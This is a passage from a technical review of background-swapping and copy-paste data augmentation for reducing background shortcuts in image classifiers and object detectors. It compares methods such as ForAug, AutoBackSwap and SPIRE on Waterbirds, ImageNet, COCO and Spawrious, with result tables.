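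*Object-Centric Data Synthesis for Category-level Object Detection* (2025) avoids this by effectively pasting the object twice. The program first arranges the real objects and extracts their edges. A diffusion model then paints a whole scene that follows those edges and resembles a reference photograph of the place where the detector will work. The painted objects are often nonsensical, so the program covers them with the real ones and adjusts the colours. This method aims to match a known environment, which helps if the environment is in fact known but does not make the background uninformative.

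One can also keep the background and generate a new object. *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition* (2026) describes a method that takes a photograph of one class and repaints the object to match a description of another class. This requires no mask, but the generator determines what the new object, such as a duck in a forest, looks like.

### Size and position

If an object always appears in the middle of the picture at about the same size, the network can also learn to rely on its position and size. The program can vary both when it pastes the cut-out. Roder and Schweighofer resize, shift and rotate each object before pasting, and report that this further improves their results.

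Nauen and colleagues base the pasted object's size on the share of the picture it filled in its own photograph and the share that the removed object filled in the new one. One version of ForAug averages the two shares. The other, which they prefer, allows any size between them. Both versions then widen the limits by 30%. If a bird filled 10% of its photograph and the removed object filled 30% of the other, the second version would choose a size between about 7% and 39%. On TinyImageNet, accuracy was about one point higher with this version than with the average. ForAug then picks a position uniformly at random. Favouring the centre or the borders lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by about a point.

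To measure the dependence on position, they divide the picture into a 3 by 3 grid, paste a reduced object into each cell in turn, and calculate

$$\text{centre bias} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean accuracy in the eight outer cells}}{\text{accuracy in the centre cell}} .$$

A network with 80% accuracy in the centre and an average of 60% elsewhere has a centre bias of 25%. Training with ForAug reduced the bias for nine of ten networks, for example from 24.0% to 16.4% for ResNet-50 and from 23.3% to 15.6% for a large vision transformer. The bias of the tenth, DeiT-S, rose from 18.9% to 19.5%. The DeiT networks, which started with less bias, are vision transformers trained with stronger conventional augmentation, including random crops that already move the object around.

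This test uses the same kind of composite as the training, which might favour ForAug. The *Corner Cases* test is a partly independent check because it pastes whole boxes instead of outlined objects. With medium-sized objects on their original backgrounds, the large vision transformer lost 8.9 points when the object moved from the centre to a corner, but only 3.9 after training with ForAug. For DeiT-S, ForAug hardly changed the loss, which went from 4.6 to 4.3 points.

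### Adding scenes without their object

Every rule so far keeps the object and its label. Chang and colleagues also train on the emptied scenes. For each picture $x$ with label $y$, they make one version $x_{\text{empty}}$ without the object and another, $x_{\text{new}}$, with the object on a changed background. The network minimises the sum of three losses:

$$L = -\log P(y \mid x) \;-\; \log\bigl(1 - P(y \mid x_{\text{empty}})\bigr) \;-\; \log P(y \mid x_{\text{new}}) .$$

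If the network gives an empty pond a 90% probability of "duck", the middle term is 2.3, and at 10% it is 0.1. The term penalizes the answer "duck" without specifying a correct one. Chang and colleagues also tried two other targets. Spreading the probability evenly over all classes did little to remove the shortcut. Spreading it evenly over all classes except the original worked better, but not as well as the loss above.

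With two classes, however, ruling out one answer means choosing the other. On Waterbirds, the middle term trains the network to answer "landbird" for an empty pond and "waterbird" for an empty forest. The emptied scenes therefore act like opposite-class composites without a bird: they pull against the correlation in the original pictures. Their results on test images with matching and mismatched backgrounds fit this account:

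| Training | Matching backgrounds | Mismatched backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.4% | 76.1% |
| With emptied scenes | 95.2% | 85.6% |
| With birds on random noise | 98.4% | 80.7% |
| With both | 94.8% | 89.6% |

Emptied scenes helped more than birds on noise on the mismatched images, but they lowered accuracy on the matching ones by three points, as expected if they discourage the network from using the background at all. Birds on noise caused no such drop. Using both kinds of image worked better than using either alone, and adding a penalty on how strongly the background pixels influence the score raised the combined result to 90.6%.

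The third term allows several kinds of new background: noise, the old background with its pixels shuffled, a background from another class, or the old background with small changes calculated to mislead the network. On Waterbirds, the misleading changes did worse than standard training, with 69.3% accuracy on mismatched images. On ImageNet-9, shuffled pixels raised accuracy from 51.5% to 57.1% on random-class composites and from 82.0% to 83.5% on original photographs. Chang and colleagues think the extra pictures of each object help the network learn the object. To support this, they measured how much a misleading background raised the probability of its own class. Emptied scenes reduced that effect the most, although shuffled pixels gave higher accuracy.

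Background swapping in the strict sense played only a small part in these experiments. Chang and colleagues left it out on ImageNet-9 because the test composites are made in the same way, which would have given it an unfair advantage. They did try it on photographs from wildlife cameras, with 15 classes of animals at 20 locations. Each camera is fixed, so its background recurs in picture after picture, and the harder test uses locations that are absent from training. The score was the AUC, which measures how well the classifier ranks the right class above the wrong ones:

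| Training | Known locations | New locations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.1% | 70.2% |
| With backgrounds from other classes | 82.7% | 70.8% |
| With emptied scenes | 86.2% | 70.4% |
| With the penalty on background pixels | 86.6% | 72.2% |
| With emptied scenes and the penalty | 86.9% | 74.0% |

A gain of 0.6 points from swapping is smaller than the variation between runs. Night pictures, small animals and partial views may be a larger obstacle than the background at a new location, and if so, no change to how the background is handled would help much. The method also needs a mask or box for every training image. Even so, it was the strongest competitor to AutoBackSwap when Roder and Schweighofer tested both in 2026.

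### Swapping in self-supervised training

The most detailed study of how often to swap comes from training without labels. Ryali and colleagues worked mainly with MoCo-v2, in which one altered version of a photograph is the query $q$ and another is the positive $k^+$. The network has to pick out the positive from a long list of other photographs, the negatives $k^-$, by the similarity of their features:

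$$L = -\log \frac{\exp(q \cdot k^+/\tau)}{\exp(q \cdot k^+/\tau) + \sum_{k^-} \exp(q \cdot k^-/\tau)} ,$$

where $\tau$ is a constant. The shortcut is easy to see. Two crops of a duck photograph usually show the same pond, so the network can match them by the water and never learn anything about ducks.

Ryali and colleagues tested grey backgrounds, random backgrounds, and random backgrounds combined with a matched negative. The matched negative is an image that keeps the query's background but has part of a random photograph in place of the object. A network that compares backgrounds will give this negative and the query very similar representations, which the loss penalises. Adding matched negatives therefore makes the background misleading, rather than just useless for the task as it is with random backgrounds alone.

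They trained a ResNet-50 in this way, then fitted a simple classifier on its features with ImageNet's labels. The table shows which images they edited:

| Edit | Query | Positive | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | no | 67.7% |
| Grey | yes | no | 67.8% |
| Random background | yes | no | 68.3% |
| Random background | no | yes | 68.2% |
| Grey | yes | yes | 69.3% |
| Random background | yes | yes | 69.1% |
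| Random background and a matched negative | yes | yes | 69.7% |

In the full versions, grey backgrounds did as well as random ones, although grey pictures look much less like real photographs. This is because MoCo-v2 stores each positive and reuses it as a negative for later queries, so grey positives become grey negatives. Grey queries are then compared with negatives that have the same background, which unintentionally reproduces the matched-negative method. When Ryali and colleagues edited only the query, the negatives were no longer grey, and the gain from grey backgrounds fell to 0.1 points, while the gain from random backgrounds was still 0.6.

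The control changes two things, because it also leaves the positive unedited. With random backgrounds, where no negatives are matched, editing the positive as well added 0.8 points. With grey backgrounds, it added 1.5. Roughly half of that gain may therefore come from editing the positive, and the rest from accidental matching. Deliberate matching adds another 0.6 points in the last row, which makes the matching explanation more convincing.

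### The useful dose

The program in these experiments edits each image with a fixed probability. For MoCo-v2, the results were:

| Probability of an edit | Grey | Random background |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69.3% | 69.1% |
| 20% | 69.3% | 69.2% |
| 30% | 69.3% | 68.6% |
| 40% | 68.8% | 67.8% |
| 50% | 68.4% | 66.8% |

Ryali and colleagues recommend giving each image a 10 to 30% chance of having its background replaced. This chance applies separately to the query and the positive, so at 20% about 36% of pairs contain at least one edited image. At 50%, random backgrounds left the network worse than no edits. BYOL, which trains without negatives, did best at 10%, and at 25% it performed the same as without edits.

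SwAV, which sorts images into clusters and trains the network to predict the cluster of one version of an image from another, was the most sensitive to how often backgrounds were replaced. Accuracy was 72.2% without edits and 73.7% with random backgrounds at 20%, but fell to 70.9% at 25% and 67.2% at 30%. With random backgrounds, the loss stayed at chance level early in training, when the network's features were still poor. With grey backgrounds, it fell quickly. Two changes fixed the problem: widening the small network that sits on top of the main one during this stage, and raising the frequency of random backgrounds gradually over the first ten passes through the data. The drop in accuracy at high frequencies was therefore at least partly due to difficulty early in training, and a gradual increase may let other methods use random backgrounds more often too.

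Even at these low rates, changing backgrounds reduced the models' reliance on them. On ImageNet-9, the background gap of MoCo-v2 fell from 11.1 points to 7.7 with grey backgrounds and to 3.8 with matched negatives. With random backgrounds, BYOL's gap fell from 6.6 to 4.6 and SwAV's from 10.9 to 9.3. Longer training without edits did not reliably shrink the gap, and BYOL's rose to 9.1. The gain in accuracy was larger with few labels. When the final classifier was trained with only 1% of ImageNet's labels, matched negatives raised MoCo-v2's accuracy from 52.0% to 56.0%.

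### No gain with labels, and a loss on scenes

In ordinary training with labels, the same edits barely changed accuracy. Ryali and colleagues got 76.4% on ImageNet without them and at most 76.6% when they applied them 10 to 50% of the time. Training more than three times as long made no difference, nor did fitting a new classifier on unedited photographs afterwards. They also found no benefit for RotNet, which learns without labels by predicting how far a picture has been rotated. They suspect that the edits help mainly when a method compares images with one another, because a shared background makes that task easy to solve.

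ForAug seems to conflict with this result because it raised ImageNet accuracy by several points in training with labels, but those large gains were for vision transformers. With a ResNet-50, the network Ryali and colleagues used, ForAug gained only 0.5 points, from 78.3% to 78.8%. It also changes the object's size and position as well as the background. Neither result rules out that background swapping reduces reliance on shortcuts, since a network can rely less on the scene while its accuracy on ordinary photographs stays the same.

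The edits lower accuracy when the classifier is meant to recognise the scene. On Places-205, where the labels are types of place, the accuracy of MoCo-v2's features fell from 28.7% to 25.8% with matched negatives. BYOL's fell from 44.5% to 42.1% with random backgrounds and to 40.0% with grey ones. Ryali and colleagues suggest a network with two outputs, only one of which learns to ignore the background.

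## New cues that pasted images introduce

Random pairing breaks the link between scene and label, but every paste leaves marks on the picture, such as a seam around the object, a patch of infilling where another object used to be, or light that falls on the object and the background from different directions. These marks make the training pictures look unlike real photographs, which can lower accuracy on real photographs even if the marks have nothing to do with the label. If they do correlate with the label, they are artifact cues, and the classifier can use them as a shortcut instead of the scene.

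The fixes for these two problems conflict. Mixing in unedited photographs makes the training set more like the pictures the classifier will be used on, but these photographs still contain the old correlation between object and background. They also make it possible for the mere presence of a seam to predict the label, which it could not do if every training picture were edited.

### Accuracy on real photographs

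Nauen and colleagues built ForAug up from plain copy-paste, one component at a time. At each step they trained a ViT-S on ImageNet and tested it on ordinary photographs:

| Component added | Accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Plain copy-paste, with the label of the background image | 31.3% | |
| A mixture of both images' labels | 32.0% | +0.7 |
| The label of the pasted object | 31.6% | −0.4 |
| More variation in the object's size | 43.0% | +11.4 |
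| Old object removed and the hole filled | 68.7% | +25.7 |
| Unedited photographs mixed in | 81.2% | +12.5 |
| Smoothed edges | 81.3% | +0.1 |
| Heavily infilled backgrounds discarded | 81.4% | +0.1 |

The same network reaches 79.1% without any composites. Training only on composites therefore lowered the score by about 10 points, even after the program had removed the old objects, and the composites helped only when combined with real photographs.

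In the first four rows, the program pastes objects onto photographs that still contain their own. For example, it might paste a goldfinch beside a laptop and label the image "goldfinch". The network has to learn that a clearly visible laptop is no evidence for "laptop", which is the wrong lesson for classifying a test photograph of a laptop. If the program removes the laptop, the goldfinch is the only object left that belongs to one of the classes. Filling the gap badly does much less harm than leaving the laptop in because, as in AutoBackSwap, the fill appears behind every class and so doesn't predict any of them.

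The three labelling rules in the first three rows gave about equally poor results. If the network could use the seam to tell which object was pasted, using the background image's label should have worked best, because the labelled object is then the untouched one, as in a real photograph. The competition between two objects seems to have mattered more than the seam, though the pasted object may also have covered the labelled one in many pictures.

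Each row adds a change to the row before, so the size of a gain depends on the order of the changes. Varying the object's size added 11.4 points here, but only about one point on TinyImageNet, where the backgrounds were already empty. A wider range of sizes may have helped mainly by sometimes making the pasted object more prominent than the object already in the background. Edge smoothing was added after the unedited photographs, so its 0.1-point gain doesn't show how much it would help a network trained only on composites.

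The timing of the unedited photographs matters too. These are the results for ViT-S on TinyImageNet, with same-class backgrounds:

| Share of unedited photographs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 72.9% |
| 20% throughout | 75.0% |
| 33% throughout | 75.2% |
| 50% throughout | 74.2% |
| Rising steadily during training | 74.9% |
| Falling steadily during training | 73.2% |
| Rising along a cosine curve | 75.7% |

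A falling share gained almost nothing, so it seems important to finish training on real photographs. This is a problem for removing a shortcut, because the pond predicts the duck again in those last photographs. Nauen and colleagues chose the schedule for accuracy on ordinary pictures and did not test it on a dataset with a shortcut as strong as the one in Waterbirds.

Another ForAug experiment suggests that networks adapt specifically to composites. A ViT-S trained on ordinary TinyImageNet photographs scored 68.9% on photographs and 60.8% on composites with uniformly placed objects. After training with ForAug, it scored 72.3% on photographs and 80.2% on composites, so composites had gone from being harder than photographs to being easier. One possible reason is that a sharp edge around the pasted object helps the network locate it, a cue that would help with every class but be useless on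 a photograph.

### Seams in object detection

The most direct tests of seams come from object detection, in which a network finds each object in a picture and draws a box around it. The usual score is average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms.

*Cut, Paste and Learn* (Dwibedi, Misra and Hebert, 2017) trained a detector to find particular kitchen products, such as one brand of rice or cola. The researchers cut the products out of studio photographs and pasted them into photographs of indoor scenes to make about 6,000 training pictures. They trained the detector only on these pictures and tested it on photographs of real kitchens. *DeePaste* (Kassel and Werman, 2021) repeated the experiment, but also erased a narrow band along each object's border and repainted it with a network trained on similar scenes and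 objects.

| Treatment of the edge | Dwibedi and colleagues | Kassel and Werman |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9 | 65.2 |
| Gaussian blur | 68.9 | 69.8 |
| Poisson blending | 58.4 | 59.2 |
| Repainted border | not tested | 73.7 |
| Each scene repeated with different blends | 73.7 | 73.9 |
| The same, with repainted borders included | not tested | 77.8 |

Poisson blending, which smooths the edge and changes the lighting on the object, did worse than no blending. Kassel and Werman report that it often hides large parts of the object. The most effective simple treatment was to train the detector on several copies of the same scene, each with a different edge. The edges don't have to look real, because the detector learns to ignore an edge that keeps changing while the box and label stay the same.

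Dwibedi and colleagues also pasted in distractors, which are products the detector was not supposed to find, and this raised the score by another 2.5 points to 76.2. Without distractors, every seam in the training pictures surrounded a target, so a network could do well by detecting seams. With distractors, it also had to use what was inside the seams. Training on real kitchen pictures still gave a higher score of 86.3, and combining real and pasted pictures gave 88.8.

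Ghiasi, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Simple Copy-Paste is a Strong Data Augmentation Method for Instance Segmentation*, found that blending had no effect. They pasted random objects from one picture into another, using COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with hand-drawn outlines around the objects. Average precision rose from 48.5 to 50.0 with or without smoothed edges. The scenes also kept their own labelled objects. A detector that relied only on seams would have missed those objects, so it could not have done well even in training.

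The objects in the kitchen pictures all had seams, and this difference probably explains much of the disagreement. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because of an experiment by Dvornik, Mairal and Schmid (2018), in *On the Importance of Visual Context for Data Augmentation in Scene Understanding*. They first found that pasting objects at random places did not improve a general object detector on PASCAL VOC, a smaller collection of everyday photographs, with any combination of blending and distractors. To find out why, they trained separate detectors for aeroplanes, bicycles, birds, boats and bottles under different conditions:

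| Labelled objects in training | Mean of the five scores |
|---|---|
| Original photographs | 50.7 |
| Original photographs and randomly placed objects | 50.7 |
| Only objects pasted into random scenes | 33.8 |
| Objects enlarged and pasted back in the same place | 51.6 |

In the last row, every labelled object had been cut out, enlarged by 20 to 50%, slightly recoloured and pasted over itself. Seams therefore marked the targets as reliably as in the kitchen pictures, yet the score did not fall. Dvornik and colleagues conclude that the wrong surroundings, not the seams, lowered the score in the third row. Their result fits the kitchen experiments better than it first appears, because they chose the type of blending at random for each object, which is close to the remedy that had worked there. Enlarging the objects is also a useful augmentation in itself, so it could hide a small loss caused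 by the seams.

Random placement raised the score for birds by 6.3 points and lowered it for boats by 5.9, perhaps because birds appear in many settings and boats mostly on water. A detector that relies on water to find boats will do well on ordinary photographs, so some of this loss is to be expected when that shortcut is weakened. Ghiasi and colleagues did benefit from random placement, but they had far more training pictures than PASCAL VOC offers.

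A recent claim that small networks are especially vulnerable rests on weaker evidence. Zamani and Abedini (2026), in *Optimizing Data Augmentation for Real-Time Small UAV Detection*, trained a detector with about 2.6 million parameters to find distant drones, and write that it overfits the artificial edges of pasted ones. They compared copy-paste with no augmentation and with a method that joins four whole pictures into a grid and varies the brightness:

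| Dataset | No augmentation | Copy-paste with varied sizes | Picture grid with varied brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone-vs-Bird | 50.6 | 52.5 | 68.0 |
| DUT-Anti-UAV | 79.9 | 78.3 | 86.9 |
| Det-Fly | 82.6 | 84.1 | 90.9 |
| Foggy Drone Dataset | 40.5 | 44.5 | 58.7 |

Copy-paste did much worse than the grid, but it still beat no augmentation on three of the four datasets. No experiment changed only the seam, so the grid may have done better for other reasons, such as showing the drones at more sizes. The seam is still a plausible explanation, because it can make up a large part of a distant drone's image. In an object of 10 by 10 pixels, 36% of the pixels lie on the border, compared with about 4% in an object of 100 by 100 pixels.

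So seams seem to do the most harm when they surround every target and nothing else, always look the same, and take up much of a small object. The number of real objects in the training set probably matters as well. Seams are less of a problem for classifiers than for detectors, because a seam shows where an object is but doesn't help identify its class if the program pastes objects of every class equally often. This may be why smoothing the edges added so little in ForAug.

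### SPIRE: sharing the edits between the labels

If a program edits some classes more than others, the marks of editing predict the label. Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, designed their method, SPIRE, around this problem. SPIRE deals with a companion object rather than a whole background, but the same reasoning applies.

One network trained to find tennis rackets in COCO was right on 86.6% of the photographs that showed a racket and a person, but on only 41.2% of those with a racket and no person. When the people in photographs with both were covered by grey boxes, the network's answer changed 63% of the time. Adding these edited pictures to the training set with the label "racket", to make the network rely less on people, can introduce a new cue. Every grey box then comes with a racket, so the network can learn to look for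 grey boxes.

SPIRE therefore has two aims. The person should appear in half of the pictures with a racket and in half of those without one. And an edited picture should be equally likely to carry either label:

$$P(\text{racket} \mid \text{artifact}) = 0.5 .$$

Plumb and colleagues illustrate the method with 200 pictures, half of them with the main object, in which 90% of the pictures with the companion also contain the main object. The program copies pictures from the two large groups and edits each copy by removing or adding one object. It makes each of the four possible kinds of edit with probability $(2p-1)/2p$, where $p$ is the 90%. This comes to 0.44, or 40 pictures out of 90. With rackets and people, the result is:

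| Picture shows | Original | Copies with an object removed | Copies with an object added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racket and person | 90 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Racket only | 10 | 40 | 40 | 90 |
| Person only | 10 | 40 | 40 | 90 |
| Neither | 90 | 0 | 0 | 90 |

All four groups are now equally large, so the person no longer predicts the racket. Half of the 80 pictures with a grey box have a racket, as do half of the 80 with an added object, so neither edit predicts the racket. An older rule, which removes either the racket or the person at random from every picture that contains one, would produce groups of 90, 55, 55 and 110. Rackets would then appear in 62% of the pictures with people and 33% of those without, so the correlation would weaken but remain.

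If half of all pictures contain a racket, a grey box with a 50% chance of a racket is uninformative. In the full COCO dataset only about 3% do, so the box is still evidence for a racket. Plumb and colleagues acknowledge that matching the chance to the dataset's overall share would remove the incentive to use this artifact. They chose 50% because it gives the largest loss to a network that relies on the artifact, and because they never measure accuracy on edited pictures.

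On the full COCO dataset, they found 29 pairs of objects in which hiding the companion changed the answer at least 40% of the time. They then retrained the last layer on SPIRE's pictures. The scores below are average precision on unedited photographs. For the balanced score, they reweighted the photographs so that the companion appeared half the time:

| Test | Before | After SPIRE |
|---|---|---|
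| COCO, as collected | 64.1 | 63.7 |
| COCO, balanced | 46.2 | 47.3 |
| UnRel | 38.9 | 41.3 |
| SpatialSense | 20.3 | 20.7 |

The difference in accuracy between photographs with and without the companion also shrank, by an average of 14% when the main object was present and 28% when it was absent. UnRel is the most useful test here because it consists of real photographs of objects in unusual arrangements and was not used in training. The gain on UnRel was 2.4 points, which is modest but larger than the variation between runs. The gain on SpatialSense, which also shows objects in unusual contexts, was smaller than that variation.

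These results don't isolate the effect of the rule about artifacts, because SPIRE also balances the companion object. Two of SPIRE's experiments suggest that an artifact cue need not cancel the benefit. When the two objects rarely occur together, SPIRE has to add objects only to pictures that end up with the label "racket" and remove them only from pictures that end up without it, so the artifact predicts the label perfectly. SPIRE still had higher balanced accuracy than the competing methods when the negative correlation was strong.

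The other case is a network that relies on aeroplanes to tell runways from streets. Editing an aeroplane can't turn a runway into a street, so the program removes aeroplanes from images that have them and adds them to images that don't. The grey boxes that replace the removed aeroplanes then correlate with the label exactly as the aeroplanes did. Balanced average precision still rose from 48.9 to 83.2, while the score on the original mix of photographs fell from 95.0 to 92.8.

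One reason may be that the test photographs contain no grey boxes, so a network that has learned to use them gets no help from them. Another may be that only the last layer was retrained, which can reweight the network's existing features but can't create a new detector for grey boxes. In a comparison on one pair of objects, retraining only the last layer gave 70.4% balanced accuracy with grey boxes and 70.2% with inpainting. Retraining the whole network gave 69.4% and 68.2%. The differences are within the variation between runs and give no sign that a more realistic fill would have helped.

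### When the seam and the background work together

SPIRE's rule covers only the artifact by itself, not its combination with the presence of a person. Among the 80 pictures with a grey box in the example, a racket appears in every picture without a person and in none with one. The same is true of the 80 pictures with an added object. A network could therefore keep using people to find rackets in unedited photographs and reverse the rule whenever it detects an edit.

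The same thing can happen with backgrounds. Suppose the images in Waterbirds were ordinary photographs. (They are actually composites, so they all have seams already.) To put each kind of bird on land and water equally often, a program could add 3,314 composites of landbirds on water and 1,001 of waterbirds on land. Waterbirds would then make up 23% of the pictures with water, 23% of those with land, and 23% of those with a seam, so neither the background nor the seam alone would predict the kind of bird.

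Together, however, the seam and the background would predict the label very well. A seam with water would always mean a landbird, and a seam with land would always mean a waterbird. Without a seam, water would mean a waterbird 85% of the time, as before. A network that followed the background in unedited pictures and predicted the opposite in edited ones would be right on 8,870 of the 9,110 pictures, or 97.4%, without using the bird at all. The background alone was enough for 95% of the original set. The background and the seam together have 0.65 bits of mutual information with the label, out of a possible 0.78, compared with 0.54 bits for the background before the program added anything.

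On new photographs, which have no seams, this network would behave exactly like the original and misclassify every landbird on water. Its near-perfect training accuracy on composites of landbirds on water would not reveal this failure.

The condition that rules this out is stricter than SPIRE's. For every background $b$ and every type of edit $a$, including none, the share of each label $y$ has to stay the same:

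$$P(y \mid b, a) = P(y) .$$

The program can meet this condition by pasting in every group, including the common ones:

| Group | Composites in the rare groups only | Composites in every group |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 photographs | 184 photographs, 3,314 composites |
| Landbird on water | 184 photographs, 3,314 composites | 184 photographs, 3,314 composites |
| Waterbird on land | 56 photographs, 1,001 composites | 56 photographs, 1,001 composites |
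| Waterbird on water | 1,057 photographs | 56 photographs, 1,001 composites |

In the last column, waterbirds make up 23% of the pictures for every combination of background and seam. But the common groups have lost most of their unedited photographs, because the rare groups had so few. Only 480 of the 9,110 pictures, or 5%, are unedited, and training on such a set is likely to lower accuracy on real photographs, as the ForAug experiments show. A compromise is to keep all the photographs and add composites in every group. A seam on a water background then no longer indicates a landbird. But the photographs still contain the original correlation between bird and background, so a network that can recognise a seam could still rely on the scene in pictures without one.

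It is less clear whether networks learn such a combined rule in practice. The label depends on whether the seam and the water occur together or separately, and LaBonte and Muthukumar's small network learned this kind of pattern more slowly than a simple shortcut, so a network may well learn to recognise the bird first. Decompose-and-Compose did well on unedited test images even though it always pairs opposite labels, which produces composites like those in the first column. But it retrains only the last layer, which adds up existing features and can't by itself represent "water, unless there is a seam". The risk of learning the combined rule should be greater when the whole network trains on the composites for a long time.

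Another approach is to train the network to produce similar features for different edited versions of the same picture. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, by Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, does this after using an image generator to paint four new backgrounds around each training bird. The training discourages features that differ between versions, such as the scenery. It wouldn't remove a trace of the editing that all the versions share, but such a trace shouldn't predict the label, since both kinds of bird are edited the same way. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 92.5%, compared with 89.6% when they left out this step and used the generated pictures as ordinary training data.

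### Cues from the size of the object

The outline of an edit can also reveal the label. Xiao and colleagues tested the network they had trained on random-class composites on backgrounds without objects. Its accuracy was 15%, slightly better than guessing, when strips of background filled the box where the object had been, and 23% when the box was black and its outline clearly visible. This supports the idea that the box itself gives information about the missing object, since a box around an insect tends to differ in size and shape from one around an instrument.

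The hole in a composite's background has the shape of the object cut from that picture, so it gives no clue to the pasted object's class as long as the program chooses the background at random. But the pasted object keeps its original size. If fish always fill half the picture and insects a tenth, a classifier can still tell them apart by size on any background. The program therefore has to vary the size as well, over ranges that overlap between classes.

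### Checks for artifact cues

The first check is to count labels, because this needs no training. Each label should make up roughly the same share of the pictures in every combination of background and edit. If the backgrounds have no labels, the class of the picture each one came from can be used instead. A second count should show how often the program managed to edit pictures of each class. ForAug produced no usable cut-out for 6,610 of ImageNet's 1.28 million training pictures. That is harmless if the failures are spread evenly, but in a small dataset the program could fail on most of a difficult class, and the network would then rarely see that class with a seam.

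To look for cues that the counts miss, one can cover each pasted object with a square of fixed size, large enough to hide its outline, and train a small classifier to predict the label from the rest of the image. If it does better than always guessing the most common label, the background, the fill or the pairing gives information about the label. Repeating the test with a box fitted to each object shows how much the object's size and shape improve the predictions.

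The combined cue from seam and background needs a different test. A tester takes unedited photographs that the trained network classifies correctly, cuts out each object, and pastes it back in the same place with the same blending as in training. The object and the scene haven't changed, so any change in the prediction must come from the edit. If the network's prediction for waterbirds on water changes to "landbird" after the edit, it has learned the reversed rule. Filling a small patch elsewhere in the picture tests the infilling in the same way.

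Training a second network on images with differently blended edges shows whether the seam around the pasted object affects accuracy. If blending the edges at random clearly improves results on real photographs, the first network was probably relying on its particular kind of seam. Object detection experiments suggest that varying the edges works better than searching for one perfect blend.

The final measurement should use unedited photographs from every group, because a network can do well on composites by using their artifacts. When a group had too few pictures, Plumb and colleagues searched the web for more until it had at least 30. Thirty pictures are enough to reveal a collapse in accuracy but not a difference of a few points, because the standard error at 80% accuracy is about 7 points. If real photographs of a rare group don't exist, same-class composites can serve as a control for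 the effects of pasting, and the test should use a different kind of edit from the training. SPIRE had trained with grey boxes, and in their additional tests on edited pictures, Plumb and colleagues evaluated it only on pictures with inpainted holes.

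## Test results: does background swapping remove the shortcut?

Background swapping nearly removes the shortcut in Waterbirds, even when the training set has no waterbirds on land and no landbirds on water. On ordinary photographs, the improvement is smaller and harder to attribute to the background. The main results come from AutoBackSwap, tested on small datasets with a strong shortcut, and ForAug, tested on ImageNet, where the background is one clue among many.

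### AutoBackSwap on Waterbirds

Roder and Schweighofer compared AutoBackSwap with seven other ways of training the same network, a pretrained ResNet-50. They ran each method five times. The methods received different amounts of information about the training pictures:

| Method | Extra information | Worst group, trained on all four groups | Worst group, trained on the two large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
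| Standard training | None | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Strong augmentation | None | 74.3% | 15.9% |
| AFR | None | 78.6% | 22.2% |
| CORAL | Background labels | 78.4% | 22.0% |
| Group DRO | Background labels | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | A set with equally large groups | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Chang and colleagues | An exact outline of every bird | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| AutoBackSwap | Rough masks for 287 pictures | 93.0% | 92.2% |

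Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced together with Waterbirds, minimises the error in whichever group is currently doing worst. AFR refits the last layer of a trained network, with more weight on pictures that the network originally got wrong. CORAL trains the network to produce statistically similar features for pictures with land and water backgrounds.

With all four groups in training, AutoBackSwap beat last-layer retraining by only 2.3 points. When Roder and Schweighofer removed the 240 pictures of waterbirds on land and landbirds on water (last column), AutoBackSwap lost 0.8 points, about the normal variation between runs. Without those pictures, every method that reweights or regroups existing pictures did worse than standard training.

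Reweighting fails here because it has nothing useful to reweight. With two groups left, it minimises

$$w_1 L_{\text{landbirds on land}} + w_2 L_{\text{waterbirds on water}} ,$$

where $L$ is the error in a group and $w$ its weight. A network that looks only at the background can bring both errors to zero, whatever the weights. Group DRO minimises the larger of the same two errors, and last-layer retraining balances the same two groups, so neither penalises the background rule. CORAL has a different problem. Every picture with land now shows a landbird, so making the features for land and water alike also makes the two kinds of bird harder to tell apart.

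Average accuracy also fell, to 68.4% with standard training, compared with 95.1% for AutoBackSwap. Half of the test pictures have mismatched backgrounds. If the standard network got nearly all the matching pictures right, it got only about 38% of the mismatched ones right, so it usually classified the bird in those by its background.

Strong augmentation, which blends pictures, exchanges patches between them and changes their colours, made the shortcut worse. Roder and Schweighofer suspect that it reinforces the bias towards the background, but they didn't test this.

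The 92.2% depended indirectly on the missing groups. Roder and Schweighofer tuned settings such as the learning rate partly on worst-group accuracy, using the version of the dataset with all four groups, and then reused those settings. Someone with no pictures of waterbirds on land could not tune them this way. The comparison between methods is still reasonable because Roder and Schweighofer tuned the other methods in the same way.

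With a vision transformer instead of the ResNet-50, AutoBackSwap reached 89.8% without the rare groups, while Chang and colleagues' method fell to 45.5%. Roder and Schweighofer converted the settings by a general recipe instead of retuning them, so part of this larger difference may come from the settings suiting one method better.

### Spawrious and Spurious Vehicles

Spawrious consists of pictures, generated by a text-to-image model, of four dog breeds in six settings, including desert and snow. In the one-to-one tasks, 90% of a breed's training pictures have that breed's own background and 10% have a background that all breeds share. In the test pictures, each breed appears on a different breed's background. In the many-to-many tasks, two breeds share one pair of backgrounds during training and the other two share another pair, and the test pictures swap the pairs. A network that relied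 only on the background would therefore always choose a breed from the wrong pair.

Each task has three versions, called easy, medium and hard, with different combinations of breeds and backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy was:

| Task | Standard training | Group DRO | Chang and colleagues | AutoBackSwap | CLIP | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, easy | 89.1% | 91.9% | 93.3% | 88.9% | 79.6% | 72.8% |
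| One-to-one, medium | 34.5% | 54.9% | 70.4% | 72.5% | 90.3% | 85.7% |
| One-to-one, hard | 71.7% | 80.1% | 74.9% | 81.4% | 79.6% | 73.4% |
| Many-to-many, easy | 81.1% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.6% | 92.4% | 85.7% |
| Many-to-many, medium | 50.7% | 47.3% | 77.8% | 78.0% | 87.2% | 81.8% |
| Many-to-many, hard | 51.3% | 47.1% | 66.7% | 64.3% | 79.9% | 73.8% |

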